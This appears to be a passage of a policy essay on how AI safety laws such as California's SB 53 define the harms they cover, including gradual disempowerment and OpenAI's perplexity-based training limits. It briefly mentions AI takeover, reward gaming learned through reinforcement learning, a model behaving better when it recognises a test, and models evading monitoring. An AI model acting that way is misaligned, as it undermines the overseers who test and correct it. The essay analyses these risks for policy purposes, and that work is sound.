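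It is unclear how much support this won. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill changed further, although some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Because the duties and the list of harms shrank together, this one case doesn't show whether a bill with SB 53's light duties and a longer list of harms would also have passed.

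Two weeks later, Newsom signed SB 243, which sets modest requirements for companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any such chatbot that could foreseeably cause certain harms. He feared that AB 1064 could amount to a total ban for minors. Both bills dealt with harm to children, so the kind of harm can't explain the different results, which suggest that the duties each bill imposed mattered.

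### Do other laws cover the rest?

In his veto message, Newsom also said that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks". How well other laws make up for a narrow one depends on what they require.

| Law | What it does | Does it require testing before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Sets safety duties for companion chatbots and lets injured users sue | No |
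| EU ban on manipulative AI practices | Bans systems that distort behaviour and cause significant harm | No |
| Fraud law | Punishes people who deceive others for gain | No |
| Product liability law | Compensates people whom a defective product injures | No, but poor testing can count against a company in court |

SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol to stop their chatbots producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals. Users who suffer an injury can claim at least $1,000 per violation. These protections cover harms far below SB 53's threshold, but an operator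 only has to have a protocol and publish it, and doesn't have to find out before launch whether it works.

The EU's ban, part of the AI Act, has applied since February 2025. It covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit someone's age, disability or poverty. Harm to one person can be enough to trigger the ban, and the Act's introduction mentions harms that accumulate over time, which OpenAI's criteria tend to exclude. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a careful company has a strong incentive to test. But the ban does not prescribe any test, and a regulator will often learn about a manipulative system only after it has hurt people.

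Fraud law deals mainly with the fraudster, and a developer is unlikely to be guilty unless it knew about the scheme and helped. Product liability reaches developers more directly. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, whose chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before he died by suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

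If a chatbot persuaded 100,000 people to put $20,000 each into a worthless investment, the harm could fall outside all of these laws. SB 53 probably wouldn't apply, and SB 243 addresses other dangers. If the advice was mistaken rather than deceptive, and the chatbot used no manipulative techniques, the EU ban wouldn't apply and there might be no fraudster to prosecute. The new directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and American product liability law usually doesn't either. A consumer protection agency might act if the developer had advertised the chatbot as a reliable adviser. Otherwise, people could lose $2 billion without anyone having had a clear duty to look for the problem.

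### Persuasion and free speech

American lawmakers have a further reason to avoid regulating persuasion, because the Constitution protects most attempts to persuade, including many false ones. In September 2024 Newsom signed a law against certain deceptive deepfakes about elections. A federal judge blocked most of it on free speech grounds three days after the veto of SB 1047. Even a duty to report can raise free speech problems. Also in September 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

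A legislature that added persuasion to SB 53 might therefore have put the new part at risk in court. That risk does not apply to rules on stolen medical records or fraud, which the Constitution does not protect, and a company could still add persuasion to its own framework. A duty to measure how persuasive a model is, without restricting its output, would probably be easier to defend than a ban, although courts have not settled this.

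### How small harms could add up

The argument about second chances depends on people being able to correct smaller harms as they go. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions this by contrasting two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

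She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. In her illustration, set in 2040, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people who have lost their jobs and trust no source of news are less able to respond to an attack on the power grid.

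Rules with a single-incident condition would miss most of this build-up. Kasirzadeh criticised a different limit in Anthropic's first safety framework, which covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". This left out cases where AI contributes through a longer chain of events, such as an arms race that ends in war.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that may not need a trigger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

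1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century.
3. If AI does most of the work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies, for instance, needs its citizens less.
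4. Losses in one area spread to others, because companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.
5. In the end, people may have too little power to reverse the process, or even to meet their basic needs.

Much of the argument depends on the third step. Oil states are a partial comparison, since their governments can also get revenue from something other than their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the change, at least when people still run them.

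In one version of the scenario, people stay rich but lose influence, and the economy appears to thrive. A severity threshold measured in deaths or dollars would not capture that loss of influence.

This does not mean that developers should add gradual disempowerment to their capability tests. A test can measure whether a model can do an accountant's job, but not how many firms will dismiss their accountants or how governments will respond. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It models a gradual loss of control with no single responsible system or defining event, and places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Tax, employment and competition policy may therefore matter more for this risk than adding domains to a safety framework.

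### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, the accounts include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down. Workers can organise, voters can change governments and public opinion can turn quickly. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the resulting conflict could cause major disruption before very advanced AI arrives.

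The objection is important but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in her account citizens resist surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that people would try to use the state to protect their economic power, while companies used their growing wealth to influence the state. Companies could plausibly obstruct people this way, but that doesn't mean the companies would win.

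SB 243 slightly supports Jedlička's view. The Florida boy's mother sued in October 2024, and California had a law on companion chatbots a year later. But lawmakers could respond quickly because everyone could recognise the victims, and a slow loss of bargaining power may never produce a case like that.

Several measurements could help settle the dispute over the next decade. The gradual accounts will look stronger if labour's share of income falls steadily as firms adopt AI and governments fail to reverse the loss of influence that follows. They will look weaker if the share recovers, or if voters win lasting protections after it falls. Researchers could also track how long institutions take to recover from AI-related shocks, such as a wave of fraud or a forged news story. Ecologists have found that some systems recover more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point, so a similar slowdown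 in institutions would support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, while quick recovery would count against it.

### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that focusing on future catastrophes takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. Researchers who study discrimination make this argument. The Chamber of Progress, an unlikely ally, used a version of it against SB 53, arguing that companies would spend time and money on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms.

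The best direct test of whether talk of catastrophic AI risk distracts from immediate harms concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

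State lawmaking shows little sign of displacement either. Iwry reports that 38 states passed more than 100 AI laws in the year before SB 53, mostly on consumer protection and bias. None had SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk.

Neither finding settles what happens inside companies, where a fixed number of staff may have to choose between two tests. People can worry about two risks at once more easily than a team can do two jobs. Developers' reporting on bias declined for a time as safety frameworks spread, but the employees whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed blamed politics and commercial pressure. To measure displacement directly, a before-and-after comparison would need developers' records of staff time and computing power, not just the tests they publish.

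## What other ways of setting scope are there?

There are at least five alternatives to a short list of catastrophes, and each would cover harms that California's definition misses. Wider incident reporting is probably the easiest, because people can report a harm without having predicted it. Regulators could also limit a model's general capability, as OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026. This avoids listing harms, but developers can't use it to decide what to test for.

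| Design | How it works | A harm it would catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended search | Developers must look for serious risks beyond a fixed list | Emotional dependence on a chatbot | A developer can search briefly and find nothing |
| Broad definition with exemptions | Every serious harm counts unless the rule exempts it | A conventional bombing planned with a model's help | Disputes over the exemptions |
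| Wider incident reporting | Developers report harms they did not have to test for | One person's death after dangerous medical advice | Somebody has already been hurt |
| Losses added up over a period | Many small losses count together | Sixty separate deaths in a year | Showing that the model contributed to each one |
| Scheduled review | Officials regularly reconsider the list | A harm nobody foresaw when the law passed | New harms must wait for the next review |

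### Searching for unlisted risks

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a continual, open-ended search for "unknown unknowns" and expected its list of tracked risks to grow. Sixteen months later, the list was shorter because OpenAI had dropped persuasion and nuclear threats. AI self-improvement, previously part of model autonomy, became its own category. The search may have contributed to OpenAI's research categories.

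The EU Code requires its signatories to search for risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, has the developer explain in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk it considered.

No signatory seems to have announced a fifth systemic risk yet. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists only the four compulsory ones. Perhaps no other risk qualifies, but developers also have a reason not to identify one. In METR's template, every risk a developer selects needs its own risk tiers and safeguards, so adding one creates a lot of work.

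Severity thresholds can also return at this later stage. METR's example tier for chemical and biological weapons starts at more than 100 deaths. The Code also names radiological weapons, but the tier leaves them out because they would probably kill relatively few people.

### Exemptions, reports and running totals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion is the best precedent for a broad definition with exemptions, but it would be hard to copy for AI. An inspector can ask why a factory needs a chemical, but a general-purpose model has millions of users with different purposes, so the developer's purpose is a poor guide to how people will use it. An AI rule would need other exemptions, such as one for harms that another law already requires someone to test for.

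Incident reporting avoids this problem because it starts from what happened. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026, first published by the Carnegie Endowment) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. But the law can gather evidence only on incidents that developers have to report. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hacking incident at OpenAI, an omission that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the bill, called a mistake.

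It is too early to judge how well California's incident reporting works. *CA SB53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names, which should at least show how many incidents the office has reviewed.

Since 2003, American regulators have required carmakers to send them regular counts of deaths, injuries and complaints, so that officials can spot a defect that hurts people one at a time. Even so, General Motors did not begin recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch until 2014, seven years after regulators had considered an investigation. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Regulators need enough skilled staff to act on the reports they receive.

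A legal definition can go further by adding up losses from separate incidents, because the total can create a duty to assess the risk in advance. SB 1047 would have counted some related cyberattacks together, but the governor vetoed the bill before anyone could see how this worked in practice.

### Reviews that can change the list

California's yearly review of SB 53 does not cover the list of harms. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations. The Legislature would then have to pass any change. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly. This process would have been faster but given one official considerable power over who had to comply.

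Even some supporters of narrow rules want regular updates. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. The same argument applies to the harms a law covers, since new AI abilities can create new dangers.

When companies review their frameworks, they can add harms or remove them. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025, the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion. A legislature worried about removals could let officials add harms by regulation but require a legislative vote to remove one.

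### Limits on computing power

SB 53 and similar laws use training compute as a rough measure of general capability. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the yearly review must consider, including whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply. Compute does fairly well on all three because developers plan their chip use in advance.

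But training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's disclosures. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this count of operations includes training after the initial stage. One commenter replied that the largest Claude models could still have taken more than 10²⁶.

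SB 53 does not cover models below its training-compute threshold, however capable they are. Legislators foresaw part of this problem and included a finding, in AGORA's copy of the law, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this could burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A law can reduce that burden by adding a revenue test, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties.

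### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Researchers measure perplexity on text that the model was not trained on. After each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two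 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was at 0.761 in November and an unreleased model was at 0.732. He did not know what the capabilities would be and warned that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This is a strong argument for a general limit, because a list of harms can include only dangers that somebody has thought of.

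Under the proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Comparing models from different companies would also take some care, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well and each has a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

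### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses what the model gains later from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures that 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models. A lower loss means better prediction, and the capability score combines many benchmarks.

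| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's model loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

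Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a company could raise its model's loss at little cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model could give the letter Z a probability of zero, and a single Z in the test text would then make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might not be able to tell whether a company had a good technical reason for changing its training method.

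Third, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach models to get high scores in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic compared four models that entered the later stages of training at about the same time. Those with stronger pretraining did better on its automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The weakest scored 3.19 and the strongest 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. The strongest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, which could have improved its behaviour.

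OpenAI has a partial answer to these criticisms, since Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He had also acknowledged that perplexity ignores progress outside pretraining and is not directly connected to tests a company can act on. Larsen and colleagues still think such a limit would be a useful first step, as long as a third party enforces it.

The comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is a good reason not to use loss alone. Kaplan suggests using loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside companies and test models before release.

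### Why a general limit doesn't choose the tests

A limit on general capability applies whether a model is most likely to help someone start a pandemic, commit fraud or cause a harm nobody has imagined. But someone still has to decide what would make it safe to exceed the limit, which means choosing which harms matter. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which mainly addresses loss of control. A company could monitor a model's reasoning perfectly and still not know whether its users were becoming emotionally dependent on it.

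A general limit also misses models that are weak overall but good at one harmful task, such as the small open model that researchers trained to be as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Google's Tracked Capability Levels and the UN Chair's reading of "capable of" avoid this problem because they concern the ability to cause a particular harm. This gives testers something specific to examine, but it again requires a list of harms.

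The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines the two approaches. It would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. These traits are easier to look for than superintelligence in general, but lawmakers have to choose them in advance and may choose badly. An article in *Reason* in November 2026 argued that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

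### Redrafting a 50-death clause

Suppose a law contains this simplified version of California's clause: "A developer must assess the risk that its model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident." A drafter could widen it in either of these ways:

- Version A, a running total: replace "in a single incident" with "in any period of twelve months".
- Version B, a broad definition: replace everything after "contribute to" with "serious harm to anyone's life, health, property or fundamental rights, unless another law requires somebody to test for that harm before release".

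| Harm | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages 60 users who die by suicide, in separate cases over a year | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hacker publishes 140,000 people's political opinions | No | No | Yes |
| 100,000 people lose $20,000 each through a chatbot's bad advice | No | No | Yes |
| A recruitment tool built on the model rejects speakers of one dialect | No | No | Disputed; another law may already require a test |

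Version A would lead to disputes about causes. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and nine in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, roughly the world rate. That is 45,000 deaths a year, and random variation alone would typically change the total by about 210 from year to year. Investigators could not detect 60 extra deaths from the total. They would have to read the conversations of people who had died, and even then they might disagree about how much the chatbot contributed.

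The developer might also argue that its chatbot had talked 200 other users out of suicide. The law would have to specify whether those saved lives offset the 60 deaths. They probably shouldn't, because if they did, a developer could leave a dangerous fault in place as long as the product did enough good elsewhere.

A fixed total also treats large and small services differently. A chatbot with 500 million users that contributed to one death per five million users would contribute to 100 deaths and cross the threshold. One ten times as dangerous but with only five million users would contribute to ten deaths and stay below it. Adding a threshold for the death rate would catch the smaller service, though a handful of deaths is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

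Under Version B, people would argue about the word "serious" and about the exemption. California's companion chatbot law would not trigger the exemption, because it requires no test before launch. But if legislators later added an easy test to that law, developers could claim the exemption and avoid a more demanding assessment. The drafter could prevent this by exempting a harm only if the other law's test is at least as thorough as the assessment it replaces.

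Version B also sets no priorities for developers, so a company could spend its time on minor harms and neglect biological weapons. A drafter could instead keep the original clause for the most expensive tests and use Version A's running total only to trigger an investigation. The total would not have to be exact for that purpose, and officials could examine the individual cases before requiring anything more of the developer.
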